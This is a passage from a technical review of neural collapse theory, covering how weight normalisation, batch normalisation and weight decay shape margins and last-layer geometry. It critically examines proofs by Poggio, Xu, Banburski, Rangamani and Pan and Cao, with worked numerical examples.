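The last bracket is the one from the exponential-loss equations, with the label y_n absorbed into the margin. Suppose a single linear layer has V = (0.6, 0.8) and receives the input (1, 0) with label +1. The margin is 0.6 and its gradient is (1, 0), so the bracket is (1, 0) − 0.6 · (0.6, 0.8) = (0.64, −0.48). Its inner product with V is 0.384 − 0.384 = 0, so V turns towards the input without changing length. Each V_k can likewise only rotate, and all growth happens in ρ, which follows its own equation.

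The multiplier ν resembles weight decay, but its sign can change. If every example has ρm = 0.9, then ν = 0.09 and the multiplier term shrinks the weights, offsetting a gradient that would lengthen them. If the scores overshoot to 1.1, then ν = −0.11 and the term lengthens the weights. In the binary experiments of Xu and colleagues, the largest margins m were about 0.002, so a network needed a ρ of about 500 to fit its labels.

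The constraint also changes how fast the weights rotate. In ordinary gradient flow, the rotation rate of layer k includes a factor of 1/ρ_k², so rotation slows as the weight norm ρ_k grows. Banburski and colleagues showed that weight normalisation removes this factor. For a linear classifier trained on the exponential loss with a single closest example, they found that the error in the weights' direction is of order 1/log t under ordinary gradient descent and t^(−log √t) under weight normalisation. Ignoring constants, these errors are about 0.1 and 10⁻¹⁸ at t = 10,000.

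### Why λ = 0 is a singular case

Every term in the equation for V_k contains the factor 1 − ρm_n, the amount by which example n falls short of its label. Without weight decay, a network with enough parameters can fit all labels exactly, which makes all these factors zero, and dV_k/dt with them. The multiplier is also zero, so nothing holds the norm at 1. An interpolating network whose V_k has norm 2 satisfies the equations for a resting point just as well as one whose V_k has norm 1. Poggio and Liao call such a point "pathological".

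Any positive λ removes the problem, and a short calculation with the equations shows how. The equation for ρ comes to rest when the average of m_n(1 − ρm_n) equals λρ. This is positive, so at least one example must fall short of its label. The equation for V_k comes to rest when

Σ (1 − ρ m_n) ∂m_n/∂V_k = V_k Σ (1 − ρ m_n) m_n.

Let S be the sum on the right. The identity holds for weights of any norm, so taking the inner product of both sides with V_k gives S = ‖V_k‖² S. If λ = 0, then S = 0 and the equation places no constraint on ‖V_k‖. If λ > 0, then S = Nλρ, which is nonzero, so dividing by it gives ‖V_k‖ = 1.

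The same algebra shows that, when ρ is constant, ‖V_k‖² changes at the rate 4λρ²(1 − ‖V_k‖²). If finite steps or rounding have pushed the norm away from 1, weight decay brings it back, more slowly for smaller λ and not at all for λ = 0. Poggio and Liao add that the random fluctuations of SGD, especially with noisy labels, may partly have the same effect without weight decay.

They also trained small four-layer networks on two classes of CIFAR-10 with the square loss. With batch normalisation and a weight decay of 0.01, training behaved well from very different starting norms (0.1, 1 and 5 per layer). With batch normalisation alone, the outcome depended strongly on the starting norm. This agrees with the theory but is weak evidence for it, because the learning rate also differed (0.1 with weight decay, 0.01 without) and the equations do not describe batch normalisation exactly.

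### What the constraint leaves out

Banburski and colleagues linked a simplified form of batch normalisation to the constraint. They dropped the mean, γ and b and held the layer's inputs fixed, which makes dividing by s the same as dividing a vector by its length. Each term they dropped could matter for neural collapse.

Unlike the constraint, batch normalisation centres the activations. A batch normalisation layer placed after the last ReLU, with b = 0, gives the features a global mean of zero. The class means can then form a simplex ETF directly, which they cannot do when the features are non-negative ReLU outputs.

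Batch normalisation also differs from the MIT constraint in how it scales units. A layer of two units whose incoming weights have norms 0.1 and 0.995 has Frobenius norm 1, so it satisfies the constraint. Batch normalisation standardises each unit separately, so it would cancel the tenfold difference between them. To allow for this, Poggio and Liao suggest reading their equations row by row, assuming that all rows have the same norm.

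A batch-normalised output also depends on the other examples in the batch. In a batch with activations 1, 3, 5 and 7, the third example has a standardised value of 0.45. If the fourth activation is 15 instead of 7, the mean rises to 6 and the third example's standardised value drops to −0.19, although its image has not changed. In the constrained model, the output for an image depends only on that image and the weights.

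The omission most relevant to collapse concerns the size of the features. Batch normalisation sets the size of the signals and leaves the weight norms free, whereas the constraint sets the weight norms and only limits how large the signals can be. If the inputs have length at most 1, no feature vector can be longer than 1, but it may be much shorter.

Xu and colleagues write that their model is equivalent to weight normalisation "but is not equivalent to the more commonly used Batch Normalization". They chose it because it is easier to formalise, and they list as an open puzzle why batch normalisation leads to better solutions. Banburski and colleagues asked the same question in 2019.

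### What weight decay does below a normalised layer

If a unit's activation feeds into batch normalisation, multiplying its incoming weights w by 10 makes its activations ten times larger across the batch. Their mean and standard deviation grow by the same factor, so the standardised values stay the same. The network's output f therefore satisfies f(aw) = f(w) for every a > 0. This property is called scale invariance, and the vector v in weight normalisation has it too.

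Differentiating f(aw) = f(w) with respect to a at a = 1 gives ⟨w, ∂f/∂w⟩ = 0, whereas a homogeneous layer has ⟨w, ∂f/∂w⟩ = f. The gradient therefore has no component along the weights, and a Lagrange multiplier fixing the weight norm would be zero. The law that gradient flow changes the squared norms of neighbouring layers at the same rate also becomes trivial, because the loss no longer changes these norms.

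Weight decay shrinks w without changing the function the network computes, but it affects how quickly training can change that function. Let r be the length of w. Because f depends only on the direction of w, its gradient at length r is 1/r times its gradient at length 1. If the gradient at length 1 has size G, a step of size η moves the weights by ηG/r, which turns w by about ηG/r² radians. The effective learning rate is therefore η/r². With η = 0.1, it is 0.001 at length 10 and 0.004 at length 5. Pan and Cao (2023), in *Towards Understanding Neural Collapse*, cite van Laarhoven (2017) and Li, Lyu and Arora (2020) among those who explain the success of weight decay this way.

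Without weight decay, the effective rate falls during training, because each step is perpendicular to w and so lengthens it slightly, adding η²G²/r² to r² by Pythagoras. Weight decay removes about 2ηλr² per step. The two balance when r⁴ = ηG²/(2λ), and at that length each step turns the weights by √(2ηλ). For SGD without momentum, with η = 0.1 and λ = 0.0005, this is 0.01 radians, a little over half a degree. Gradient flow has no such balance, because only steps of finite size lengthen the weights. Weight decay would therefore shrink r towards zero, and the effective rate would grow without limit.

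Weight decay can therefore change the function directly only through weights whose scale no later layer cancels. In a network with batch normalisation after every hidden layer and no biases, the next normalisation cancels any common factor multiplying all the γ's in a layer. Only the overall scales of the last normalisation layer's γ's and the classifier W above it affect the output.

### Batch normalisation turns weight decay into a limit on the features

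Pan and Cao built their theory on these two exceptions. They consider a classifier without biases on a balanced dataset of C classes, trained with cross-entropy, with a batch normalisation layer (b = 0) directly before the final linear layer. They apply weight decay only there:

L_reg = L + (λ/2)(‖γ‖² + ‖W‖²),

where L is the average cross-entropy and γ is now the vector of all the scale factors.

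The link to the features is exact. Over any batch, each standardised activation has an average square of 1. Multiplying by the unit's γ makes the average γ², and adding over all units gives

average of ‖h(x)‖² = ‖γ‖².

Decaying γ penalises the features themselves, so this architecture has a real counterpart to the feature penalty in the unconstrained features model. However, both γ and W must be decayed. If weight decay acts on W alone, the network can scale γ up and W down by the same factor, which lowers the penalty without changing the scores, and the feature norm has no limit.

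Pan and Cao measure collapse using cosines between feature vectors, after subtracting the global mean, which is zero under their assumptions. For each class, intra_c is the average cosine between all pairs of its features. For each pair of classes, inter is the average cosine between features of one and features of the other. Full collapse gives intra_c = 1 and inter = −1/(C−1), but these values do not guarantee full collapse because cosines ignore length. If the features of a class lie along one ray at different distances from the origin, intra_c is still 1.

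Their first theorem (2.1) does not mention batch normalisation. It assumes at least three classes, at least as many feature dimensions as classes, a root-mean-square feature norm of at most α, and ‖W‖ ≤ √C β. Under these limits cross-entropy cannot fall below

L_min = log(1 + (C−1) exp(−(C/(C−1)) αβ)).

If the loss is within ε of L_min, then for all but a fraction δ of the classes, or of the pairs of classes in the case of inter,

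intra_c ≥ 1 − O((e^(O(Cαβ))/(αβ)) √(ε/δ)),

inter ≤ −1/(C−1) + O((e^(O(Cαβ))/(αβ)) (ε/δ)^(1/6)).

A similar bound covers the angle between each class mean and its classifier weights.

The proof reaches L_min through four inequalities. Cross-entropy is convex in the scores, so replacing the features of a class by their mean cannot raise the average loss. Replacing the scores of the wrong classes by their average cannot raise it either. The loss for class c then depends only on q_c, the inner product of its mean feature with its centred weight vector, and averaging the q_c over the classes cannot raise the loss. The average q_c is at most αβ, the product of the two norm limits. Equality throughout requires the conditions that together make up neural collapse: all wrong classes have equal scores, all the q_c are equal, every class mean is parallel to its weights, and no length is lost when the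 features of a class are averaged.

When the loss is slightly above L_min, each inequality is nearly an equality. If the function being averaged is strongly convex, with curvature at least a > 0, a gap of ε in such an averaging step means the variance of the averaged values is at most 2ε/a. A small excess loss therefore implies a small departure from collapse.

The theorem gives stronger guarantees for smaller norms, except when αβ is close to zero. The formula for L_min shows why. Suppose there are ten classes, and the features of each class scatter, in directions that W maps to zero, until the class mean is half as long as the features. The within-class cosine is then about 0.25. This scatter raises the loss from 0.68 to 1.38 at αβ = 2, but only from 0.00001 to 0.011 at αβ = 12. When the norms are large, badly scattered features have almost as low a loss as collapsed ones, so a low loss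 is weak evidence of collapse.

The second theorem (2.2) uses weight decay to bound the norms. With α = ‖γ‖ and ‖W‖ = √C β, the penalty (λ/2)(α² + Cβ²) is at least √C λαβ, with equality when γ and W have the same norm. The regularised loss is thus at least

log(1 + (C−1) exp(−(C/(C−1)) t)) + √C λ t, where t = αβ.

The first term falls as t grows and the second rises, so their sum is smallest at a finite t. For ten classes and λ = 0.005, this t is 5.79 and the minimum is about 0.106, of which cross-entropy contributes 0.014 and the penalty 0.092. At the minimum, the correct class has a probability of about 0.986, and γ and W each have norm 4.3. Any network whose regularised loss is close to 0.106 must have a t close to 5.79, so the first theorem applies.

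Written out, the result for a loss within ε of the minimum (with λ < 1/√C and ε < λ) is

intra_c ≥ 1 − ((C−1)/C) √(128 K ε (1−δ)/δ), with K = (Ce/λ)^(κC),

for all but a fraction δ of the classes. The bound for the angle between weights and means has the same form, and the one for inter again shrinks only with the sixth root of ε. K falls as λ rises, and from this Pan and Cao conclude that more weight decay gives a stronger guarantee of collapse at the same ε.

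The constants are so loose that the theorem gives no useful guarantee for any actual training run. Pan and Cao describe κ as a small constant, but the range of scores that their proof allows makes it larger than 1. Even with κ = 1, K is about 10³⁷ for ten classes and λ = 0.005. To guarantee a within-class cosine of 0.9 in nine of the ten classes, the loss would have to be within 10⁻⁴² of its minimum, but double-precision arithmetic resolves only about sixteen significant digits. Most of the looseness comes from the curvature a, for which the proof uses the lowest value over all scores that the norm limits permit. That value is around 10⁻²⁹ in this example, whereas the curvature at the optimum is 0.014.

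A bound this loose also cannot establish that collapse increases with weight decay. K falls as λ rises, but the departure from collapse can grow even while its upper bound falls. The theorem does establish that, for a fixed λ, the angles must approach those of neural collapse as the regularised loss approaches its minimum, whatever the optimiser and the layers below. It assumes that those layers can produce the required features and that training finds them.

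### Experiments with and without batch normalisation

In a controlled test, Pan and Cao trained fully connected ReLU networks with four and six layers on synthetic data with 8,000 points in 16 dimensions and four classes. Randomly chosen hyperplanes separated the classes in one dataset, and a small random network assigned the labels in the other. Half of the networks had a single batch normalisation layer, placed where the theorem requires it. Weight decay ranged from 0.0001 to 0.01. Pan and Cao reported results for the worst class and the worst pair of classes, a stricter test than the usual averages.

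With batch normalisation, collapse increased smoothly with weight decay as long as the network could still fit its data. Without batch normalisation, the trend was unstable or reversed. During training, the cosines in the normalised networks kept improving as the loss fell, while those in the other networks hardly changed after the first few epochs, even though the loss kept falling.

Another experiment, with λ = 0.005, set the feature norm directly by fixing every entry of γ at a constant between 0.02 and 1. Smaller norms went with stronger collapse in three of the four settings, as the theorem would suggest. In the fourth, a six-layer network on the hyperplane data, collapse was almost perfect at every norm. The evidence is mixed at other values of weight decay, where Pan and Cao report in a caption that collapse was stronger at higher norms in most cases. They attribute an initial weakening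 at the smallest norms to the network's failure to fit the data. The abstract of the journal version (Pan and Cao, 2026) no longer lists a lower feature norm among the findings.

For the tests on images, Pan and Cao trained two convolutional networks, VGG11 and VGG19, with and without batch normalisation. They used 8,000 images from CIFAR-10 or CIFAR-100, 300 epochs, the Adam optimiser, an initial learning rate of 0.001 and six values of weight decay from 0.0003 to 0.01. In most cases the normalised networks collapsed further, and more so with stronger weight decay. These runs match the theorem's setting only loosely, because the standard VGG design has batch normalisation after its convolutional layers but not in the fully connected layers that follow, so γ does not fix the norm of the last-layer features.

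On ImageNet32, a version of ImageNet with small images and 1,000 classes, the VGG results contradicted the prediction. Pan and Cao compared VGG11, VGG19 and a ResNet, all with batch normalisation, using 100,000 training images. The ResNet performed best and collapsed most, and its collapse increased with weight decay. In the VGG networks, stronger weight decay brought the features within each class closer together in angle, but it also raised the cosines between classes, which should have fallen towards −1/999. Pan and Cao conclude that with many classes the optimisation matters more than their bound, which ignores it. The bound is not very informative with 1,000 classes anyway, because the number of classes appears in the exponent of K. It also requires a loss close to the minimum, which heavy weight decay may have kept the weaker VGG networks from reaching.

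## The square loss with weight decay: why margins become equal

In the MIT model, only the overall scale ρ can grow, and weight decay acts on ρ alone. With the square loss, ρ has an equilibrium with a simple formula, which also gives the distance between a trained network's outputs and its labels. The group's main claim about this loss, that training with weight decay brings the margins of all examples to the same value, is based on this formula.

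### Where the scale settles

For two classes, let μ be the mean of the margins m_n over the training set and M the mean of their squares. Multiplying out the loss gives

L = (1/N) Σ (1 − ρ m_n)² + λρ² = 1 − 2ρμ + ρ²(M + λ).

For fixed directions V_k this is a parabola in ρ. Gradient flow moves ρ at the rate

dρ/dt = 2μ − 2ρ(M + λ),

which is zero at

ρ_eq = μ/(M + λ).

ρ grows when it is below this value and shrinks when it is above it. If μ is negative, as it is for about half of all random initialisations, ρ shrinks towards zero until the weights have rotated enough to make μ positive.

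When all margins are equal, M = μ², and every output, multiplied by its label, is μ²/(μ² + λ). It falls short of 1 by the interpolation gap

ε = λ/(μ² + λ).

If μ = 0.002, a typical size in the group's experiments, and λ = 0.000001, then μ² + λ = 0.000004 + 0.000001 = 0.000005, so ρ = 0.002/0.000005 = 400. The output is 400 · 0.002 = 0.8 and the gap is 0.2. Without weight decay, ρ would be 500 and the output exactly 1.

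Weight decay with any positive λ prevents a perfect fit. The gap between the outputs and their labels is small only if λ is much smaller than μ². At λ = μ², the outputs are half their labels.

### Mean margin and spread

Substituting ρ_eq into the loss leaves an expression that depends only on the directions of the weights. With σ² = M − μ² for the variance of the margins, it is

L = 1 − μ²/(M + λ) = (σ² + λ)/(μ² + σ² + λ).

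This reduced loss falls as the ratio μ²/(σ² + λ) rises, so training gains from a larger mean margin and from a smaller spread.

Unequal margins increase the square loss because the same ρ multiplies every example's margin. If one margin is 0.002 and another is 0.004, ρ = 500 gives outputs of 1 and 2, and ρ = 250 gives 0.5 and 1. No value of ρ brings both outputs to the target of 1. An exponential loss is lower at an output of 2 than at 1, but the square loss is as high at 2 as at 0.

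When λ = 0, the reduced loss becomes σ²/(μ² + σ²), which is zero for every solution with equal margins, whether the margins are large or small. The square loss alone therefore favours equal margins. Weight decay adds a preference for a large mean margin, and a larger λ reduces the effect of the spread on the loss.

### Does the optimum have equal margins?

*Dynamics in Deep Classifiers Trained with the Square Loss* contains a lemma that an overparameterised ReLU network, trained to convergence with weight decay and weight normalisation, has the same margin on every training example. The paper calls this property symmetric quasi-interpolation. The proof starts from the reduced loss and the largest margin m̄ possible for the given data and architecture. It assumes that the network is "expressive enough to attain any value" and concludes that the loss is smallest when σ² = 0 and μ = m̄.

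That conclusion is correct if all examples can reach m̄ together, because that solution has both the largest mean and no spread. But the examples share the same weights, and a rotation that raises some margins may lower others. Suppose a network can reach only two solutions. In the first, all margins are 0.002. In the second, half are 0.002 and half are 0.004, so μ = 0.003 and σ² = 0.000001.

| λ | Loss with all margins 0.002 | Loss with half 0.002, half 0.004 |
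|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.100 |
| 0.0000001 | 0.024 | 0.109 |
| 0.0000008 | 0.167 | 0.167 |
| 0.000001 | 0.200 | 0.182 |
| 0.00001 | 0.714 | 0.550 |

Equal margins give the lower regularised loss only when λ is below 0.0000008. In the worked case above, λ is 0.000001, so unequal margins give a lower loss. The claim therefore holds only if λ is small enough or the equal-margin solution also has the largest mean margin.

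A real network can also vary its margins continuously, which makes exact equality harder to reach. Recall that V_k is at rest when

Σ (1 − ρ m_n) ∂m_n/∂V_k = V_k Σ (1 − ρ m_n) m_n.

If all margins equal μ, the factor 1 − ρμ is the same for every example. Weight decay keeps it above zero, so it cancels, leaving

(1/N) Σ ∂m_n/∂V_k = μ V_k.

This is the condition for the mean margin to be stationary. With weight decay, a network with equal margins can therefore be at equilibrium only if no small rotation of a layer changes the mean margin to first order. Without weight decay, the factor is zero and the condition no longer applies.

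A linear classifier with two inputs can violate this condition. Let the inputs be (1, 0) and (0, ½), both with label +1. With weights w = (w₁, w₂), the outputs are w₁ and w₂/2, and minimising the penalised square loss gives outputs of

1/(1 + 2λ) and 1/(1 + 8λ).

At λ = 0.01 the two outputs are 0.98 and 0.93. The shorter input needs a larger weight to reach its label, so weight decay reduces its output more. As λ goes to zero both outputs approach 1, but the shorter input's output stays about four times as far from its label as the other output is.

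A deep network can change its features, so it may come closer to equal margins than this classifier, but the lemma does not show that its margins must become equal. The unconstrained features model satisfies the condition at its optimum because every example has its own feature vector, and each vector is penalised in the same way. The MIT group says its proof avoids assuming free features, but the assumption that a network can attain any value plays much the same role.

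In the August 2022 version of their paper, Xu and colleagues listed equal margins as an assumption and supported it with an informal argument. An interpolating network has equal margins at λ = 0, so if the solution changes continuously with λ, the margins should stay close to one another when λ is small. By December 2022 they had made the assumption a lemma. The informal argument is safer because it implies only that the margins are nearly equal for small λ. But Xu and colleagues also expected the differences between margins to be much smaller than the interpolation gap. In the linear example the two outputs differ by about 6λ and the average gap is about 5λ, so the difference is as large as the gap however small λ is.

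### Why the starting scale matters

Let ρ₀ be the smallest scale at which the network can fit its labels. If the largest margin it can achieve on every example is 0.002, ρ₀ is 500. The network can also fit the labels at larger scales, with smaller margins. All of these fits have zero loss when λ = 0, so which one training finds depends on the starting point.

Suppose ρ starts far below ρ₀. Then ρm_n is close to zero for every example, all the factors 1 − ρm_n are close to 1, and the equation for the directions reduces to

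dV_k/dt ≈ 2ρ (∂μ/∂V_k − μ V_k).

This is gradient ascent on the mean margin. Training first rotates the weights towards a large mean margin, and the spread of the margins matters only once the outputs approach their labels. Xu and colleagues saw some of the largest margins shrink during training, which is consistent with this order. Because ρ rises from below, the network tends to reach the solutions that fit the data with small ρ and large margins first, even without weight decay.

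Poggio and Liao had concluded that ρ grows steadily from a small start until it reaches equilibrium. The later papers allow it to dip on the way. Combining the loss with the equation for ρ gives

L = 1 − ρ(μ + ½ dρ/dt).

Gradient flow never raises L, so if ρ temporarily shrinks, the mean margin μ must grow to compensate. This argument assumes that training escapes any poor stationary point it reaches.

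Poggio, Liao and Xu (2022), in *Generalization in deep network classifiers trained with the square loss*, add that starting from small weights has a stronger effect in deep networks whose lower layers are free to grow. If all L layers have the same norm r, then ρ = r^L, and at small scales r grows at a rate of about 2μr^(L−1). In a six-layer network, halving r makes the next doubling take sixteen times as long. The weights also change direction more slowly, but a smaller start requires more doublings, so they turn further before the network is large enough to fit its labels.

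If ρ instead starts large, at 5,000, margins of only 0.0002 are enough to fit the labels. When the last layer receives at least as many features as there are training examples, the classifier can usually produce such margins from nearly random features. Training can then fit the data while the lower layers barely change.

*Dynamics in Deep Classifiers Trained with the Square Loss* gives an explicit family of poor solutions. For example, if a network fits its labels at ρ = 500 and its classifier points along the features, rotating the classifier by 60 degrees halves every margin, and doubling ρ to 1,000 then makes every output exactly 1 again. All margins are equal at 0.001 and the features of each class still coincide, but the classifier no longer lines up with them, so NC3 fails. Without weight decay, training leaves this network unchanged because its loss is zero.

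With weight decay λ = 0.000001, the reduced loss is 0.5 for the rotated classifier and 0.2 for the aligned one, and it falls steadily as the classifier rotates back into alignment. So in this family weight decay restores both the larger margin and the alignment.

Other poor fits may be harder to leave. For a network with smooth activations, the solutions with zero loss form a surface whose dimension is the number of weights minus the number of examples. One of the MIT group's networks has 3,519,335 weights, so with 10,000 training images the surface would have about 3.5 million dimensions. For networks with a very wide first layer and narrowing layers above it, the surface is connected, but it may still bend so that ρ first increases along every short path to a smaller ρ. Weight decay then stops at a local minimum, so the group describes it as a bias towards small ρ, with no guarantee of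 reaching the smallest.

### Two classes of CIFAR-10

Poggio and Liao also trained small networks without batch normalisation or weight decay. Each layer started with a norm of 5, 15 or 30, so ρ started at 625, about 51,000 or 810,000. The results depended strongly on the initialisation, and Poggio and Liao found it remarkable that small initial norms still gave good results. Most of these initial norms were larger than those in their runs with batch normalisation, which makes the two sets of runs hard to compare.

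The published description of the run with both batch normalisation and weight decay is also inconsistent. In the caption, Poggio and Liao give a weight decay of 0.01 and, two sentences later, no weight decay. They also describe a convolutional network as four fully connected layers. In the companion paper of 2022, Poggio and colleagues describe three convolutional layers followed by one fully connected layer and give only the value of 0.01, so weight decay was almost certainly used.

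Xu and colleagues measured the margins more directly. They trained a network with four convolutional and two fully connected layers on 10,000 CIFAR-10 images from two classes, using weight normalisation, the square loss and λ = 0.001. Over 1,000 epochs, the histogram of margins narrowed markedly. They then repeated the training ten times, with and without weight decay, for starting scales between 0.8 and 1.5.

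With weight decay, the final margins had a bell-shaped distribution with a standard deviation of about 0.0001. Xu and colleagues give the typical margin as 0.002 in one place and 0.005 in another, so the standard deviation is between 2% and 5% of the margin. Without weight decay, the margins were smaller and varied between runs, but they were nearly equal within each run.

The margins were more equal without weight decay, as the reduced loss predicts. The square loss alone equalises the margins of a network that fits its labels, while weight decay makes them larger and less dependent on the initialisation. Xu and colleagues attribute the spread that remains under weight decay to mini-batch noise. The linear example suggests that weight decay itself may also contribute, because it can leave margins unequal even when training uses the full gradient.

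The reported λ does not fit the formula. With λ = 0.001 and margins of 0.002, ρ_eq is about 2 and the outputs reach only 0.004, which is 99.6% short of the target. With margins of 0.005, they are still 98% short. But Xu and colleagues describe their networks as quasi-interpolating and put the ρ needed for a perfect fit at about 500. One possible explanation is that the lower layers had fixed norms above 1. If the product of these norms were 100, a penalty of 0.001 on the top scale would amount to only 0.0000001 on ρ. Without knowing the effective λ, it is hard to use these runs as a quantitative test of the equilibrium, though they support the qualitative predictions about spread and starting scale.

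### Ten classes and cross-entropy

Banburski, De La Torre and colleagues (2021), in *Distribution of Classification Margins*, tested the equal-margin prediction on all ten classes of CIFAR-10. They used cross-entropy, to which Poggio and Liao had expected the prediction to extend. But cross-entropy does not penalise scores that overshoot, so the argument about a single ρ serving all examples does not apply, and a failure here would be only weak evidence against the theory for the square loss.

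Their main network had four convolutional layers, one fully connected layer and 273,546 weights. They trained it by SGD for 200 epochs at a constant learning rate of 0.01. They computed each image's margin by subtracting the highest other class score from the correct class's score and dividing the difference by the network's scale, then plotted the 50,000 margins in increasing order. If all margins were equal, the curve would be flat.

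In a first set of runs, the curve was far from flat after 200 epochs. A few images had very small margins, a similar number had very large ones, and the curve was flatter in between. When Banburski and colleagues used both batch normalisation and an L2 penalty (the coupled form of weight decay), the curve flattened over time. Without either one, they saw no clear flattening. They took this as evidence that collapse requires both.

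The evidence does not fully support that conclusion. Banburski and colleagues compared plotted curves and did not measure the spread. The flattening also varied by class and was stronger for trucks than for cats. For networks with batch normalisation, they report in their appendix some flattening in certain classes and describe regularisation as increasing the effect, which suggests a difference of degree. Margins also converge very slowly under cross-entropy, so 200 epochs may have been too few for any of the networks.

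Banburski and colleagues also examined a consequence of equal margins. If all training images in a class have the same features, they are interchangeable, and one image per class should be enough to fix the decision boundary. They trained a network until it classified every training image correctly, kept only the 200 images with the smallest margins, and continued training. Test accuracy fell by about 2.9 percentage points, or by only 0.2 with the best learning rate and batch size.

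They kept the 200 images with the smallest margins, so this experiment does not show that any other 200 would have done as well. In another experiment, they replaced one training image with a test image and continued training, averaging the results over 1,000 trials. Replacing the image with the smallest margin changed the test loss and ρ much more than replacing a random one, which suggests that the images were not interchangeable.

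Banburski and colleagues also compared two networks trained on cars and birds, with starting weights drawn from the same random distribution. Of the 200 images with the smallest margins in one network, about 63% were also among the 200 smallest in the other. Two random sets of 200 from the 10,000 training images would share only about 2%, so many of the same images were hard for both networks, and the margins still depended heavily on the inputs at the end of training. Banburski and colleagues instead stress the images that differed, and consider this randomness consistent with the prediction that all examples end up equivalent.

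## From symmetric outputs to neural collapse: the proof and its premises

Two theorems from the MIT group connect equal margins, a property of a network's outputs, to neural collapse, a property of the features and classifier weights behind those outputs. Both assume that the network's outputs fall short of their labels in the same way on every training example, and conclude that the last layer has the geometry of neural collapse.

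### The two theorems

Rangamani and Banburski consider a homogeneous ReLU network with C outputs, trained with the square loss on N examples of each class, with weight decay λ on every layer. Weight decay prevents an exact fit, so they assume symmetric quasi-interpolation, in which every training example scores 1 − ε for its correct class and ε/(C−1) for each other class, with the same ε throughout. With ten classes and ε = 0.1, each training example scores 0.9 for its own class and about 0.011 for every other class. They compare this pattern to label smoothing, which replaces the training labels 1 and 0 with slightly less extreme numbers.

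In 2022, Rangamani and Banburski presented a proof at the signal-processing conference ICASSP that for λ above 0, every critical point of gradient flow with this property satisfies NC1 to NC4. A critical point is a set of weights at which gradient flow stops. The theorem doesn't show that training reaches such a point, and they listed removing the symmetry assumption as future work.

In August 2022, Xu and colleagues only conjectured, in a footnote, that symmetry for more than two classes should follow from the training dynamics. By December they had turned this into a lemma too, and *Dynamics in Deep Classifiers Trained with the Square Loss* describes the resulting proof as "free of any assumption".

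The December theorem is about the weight-normalised network from the two-class analysis, in which only the last layer W_L = ρV_L can grow and the penalty is λρ². It also uses centred labels, in which the entry for each wrong class is −1/(C−1) instead of 0. With three classes, an example of the first class has the label (1, −½, −½). Symmetric quasi-interpolation now means that the outputs are 1 − ε times the label, for example (0.9, −0.45, −0.45) when ε = 0.1. The conclusion is again NC1 to NC4, this time for points at which SGD with class-balanced mini-batches stops.

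### From outputs to weights

The algebra for NC3 is the same in both settings. Since W_L carries the whole scale ρ in the weight-normalised network, λρ² equals λ‖W_L‖², which is ordinary weight decay on the last layer. Let the residual r_c(x) be the label of class c minus its score on x. Setting the gradient with respect to the classifier vector w_c to zero gives

λ w_c = average over all training examples of r_c(x) h(x).

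At equilibrium, each classifier vector is therefore a sum of feature vectors weighted by the residuals. Under symmetric quasi-interpolation, r_c is ε on the examples of class c and −ε/(C−1) on all others. Because the residual is constant within a class, only the class means matter:

λ w_c = (ε/C) [μ_c − (1/(C−1)) Σ_{j≠c} μ_j].

The means of the other classes add up to Cμ_G − μ_c, and substituting this leaves

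w_c = k (μ_c − μ_G), with k = ε/(λ(C−1)).

The multiplier k is the same for every class, which is NC3.

NC2 takes one more step. Write d_c for the centred class mean μ_c − μ_G. With centred labels, the scores of class c average to zero over the training set, so ⟨w_c, μ_G⟩ = 0. Hence ⟨w_c, d_c⟩ is the score of class c on its own examples, 1 − ε, and ⟨w_c, d_j⟩ is its score on the examples of another class j, −(1−ε)/(C−1). Replacing d_c with w_c/k gives

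‖w_c‖² = k(1−ε) and ⟨w_c, w_j⟩ = −k(1−ε)/(C−1).

All classifier vectors have the same length, and every pair has cosine −1/(C−1). The centred class means also have these properties, since they are the classifier vectors divided by k.

NC4 also follows. The centred means are perpendicular to μ_G, so the class means themselves have equal length. The class with the highest score k⟨d_c, h⟩ is therefore the class whose mean is closest to h.

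Suppose a network has three classes and three features, with λ = 0.0003 and ε = 0.1, so that k is about 167. If the class means are (0.16, 0.07, 0.07), (0.07, 0.16, 0.07) and (0.07, 0.07, 0.16), the global mean is (0.1, 0.1, 0.1), so d₁ = (0.06, −0.03, −0.03) and w₁ = (10, −5, −5). The first class scores 1.6 − 0.35 − 0.35 = 0.9 on its own mean, as required, and any two classifier vectors are 120 degrees apart.

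Weight decay enters through the left-hand side of the last-layer equation. If λ = 0 and the network fits its labels exactly, every residual is zero and the equation becomes 0 = 0 for any classifier. This is why training without weight decay leaves a classifier at 60 degrees to its features unchanged. If λ is positive, a perfect fit would force w_c to be zero, but a network with a zero classifier could not fit the labels. Some residuals must therefore remain, and they tie the classifier to the features. A very small λ is enough, since ε shrinks roughly in proportion to λ and their ratio, which sets k, stays about the same.

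### Why the labels have to be centred

The ICASSP theorem uses one-hot labels, and with these no critical point with λ > 0 can satisfy its premise. The residuals are the same as before, so the last-layer equation again makes each w_c a multiple of d_c. The centred means add up to zero, and so do the classifier vectors. Because the network has no biases, the C scores of any input must also add up to zero. But under the premise they add up to (1 − ε) + (C−1) · ε/(C−1) = 1. The theorem is therefore only vacuously true, since no network meets its conditions.

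The August 2022 proof by Xu and colleagues has the same problem. They derive that every normalised classifier vector has inner product 1/(ρC) with the global mean, and also that the vectors sum to zero. Adding the inner products over the C classes gives 1/ρ, but the total must be 0 if the vectors sum to zero.

Xu and colleagues had centred the labels by December, which removes the contradiction because the scores then sum to zero by design. They say they did this because there are no biases. An unpenalised last-layer bias of 1/C for each class would also work. Without either change, one-hot labels in the unconstrained features model lead to orthogonal class means instead of a simplex ETF.

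### The kernel gap

The algebra so far for NC2, NC3 and NC4 uses only class means, so NC1, which requires the features within a class to coincide, needs a separate argument. Rangamani and Banburski argue briefly that because the network's outputs are the same for every example of a class, the features are too.

This does not follow. The classifier multiplies the features by W_L, so two feature vectors give the same outputs whenever W_L maps their difference to zero. The set of such differences, the kernel of W_L, is usually large because a network has many more features than classes. In the two-class network of Xu and colleagues, the last hidden layer has 1,024 features, and at full collapse the two classifier vectors are opposite, so the kernel has 1,023 dimensions. The possibility that features of the same class differ by a vector in the kernel can be called the kernel gap.

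In the three-class example, the kernel consists of all multiples of (1, 1, 1), since the entries of each classifier vector sum to zero. Suppose half the examples of each class lie 0.04 above their class mean in every coordinate and the other half 0.04 below. The first class then has features (0.20, 0.11, 0.11) and (0.12, 0.03, 0.03). Both give the scores 0.9, −0.45 and −0.45, but they are 0.139 apart, more than the 0.127 between two class means.

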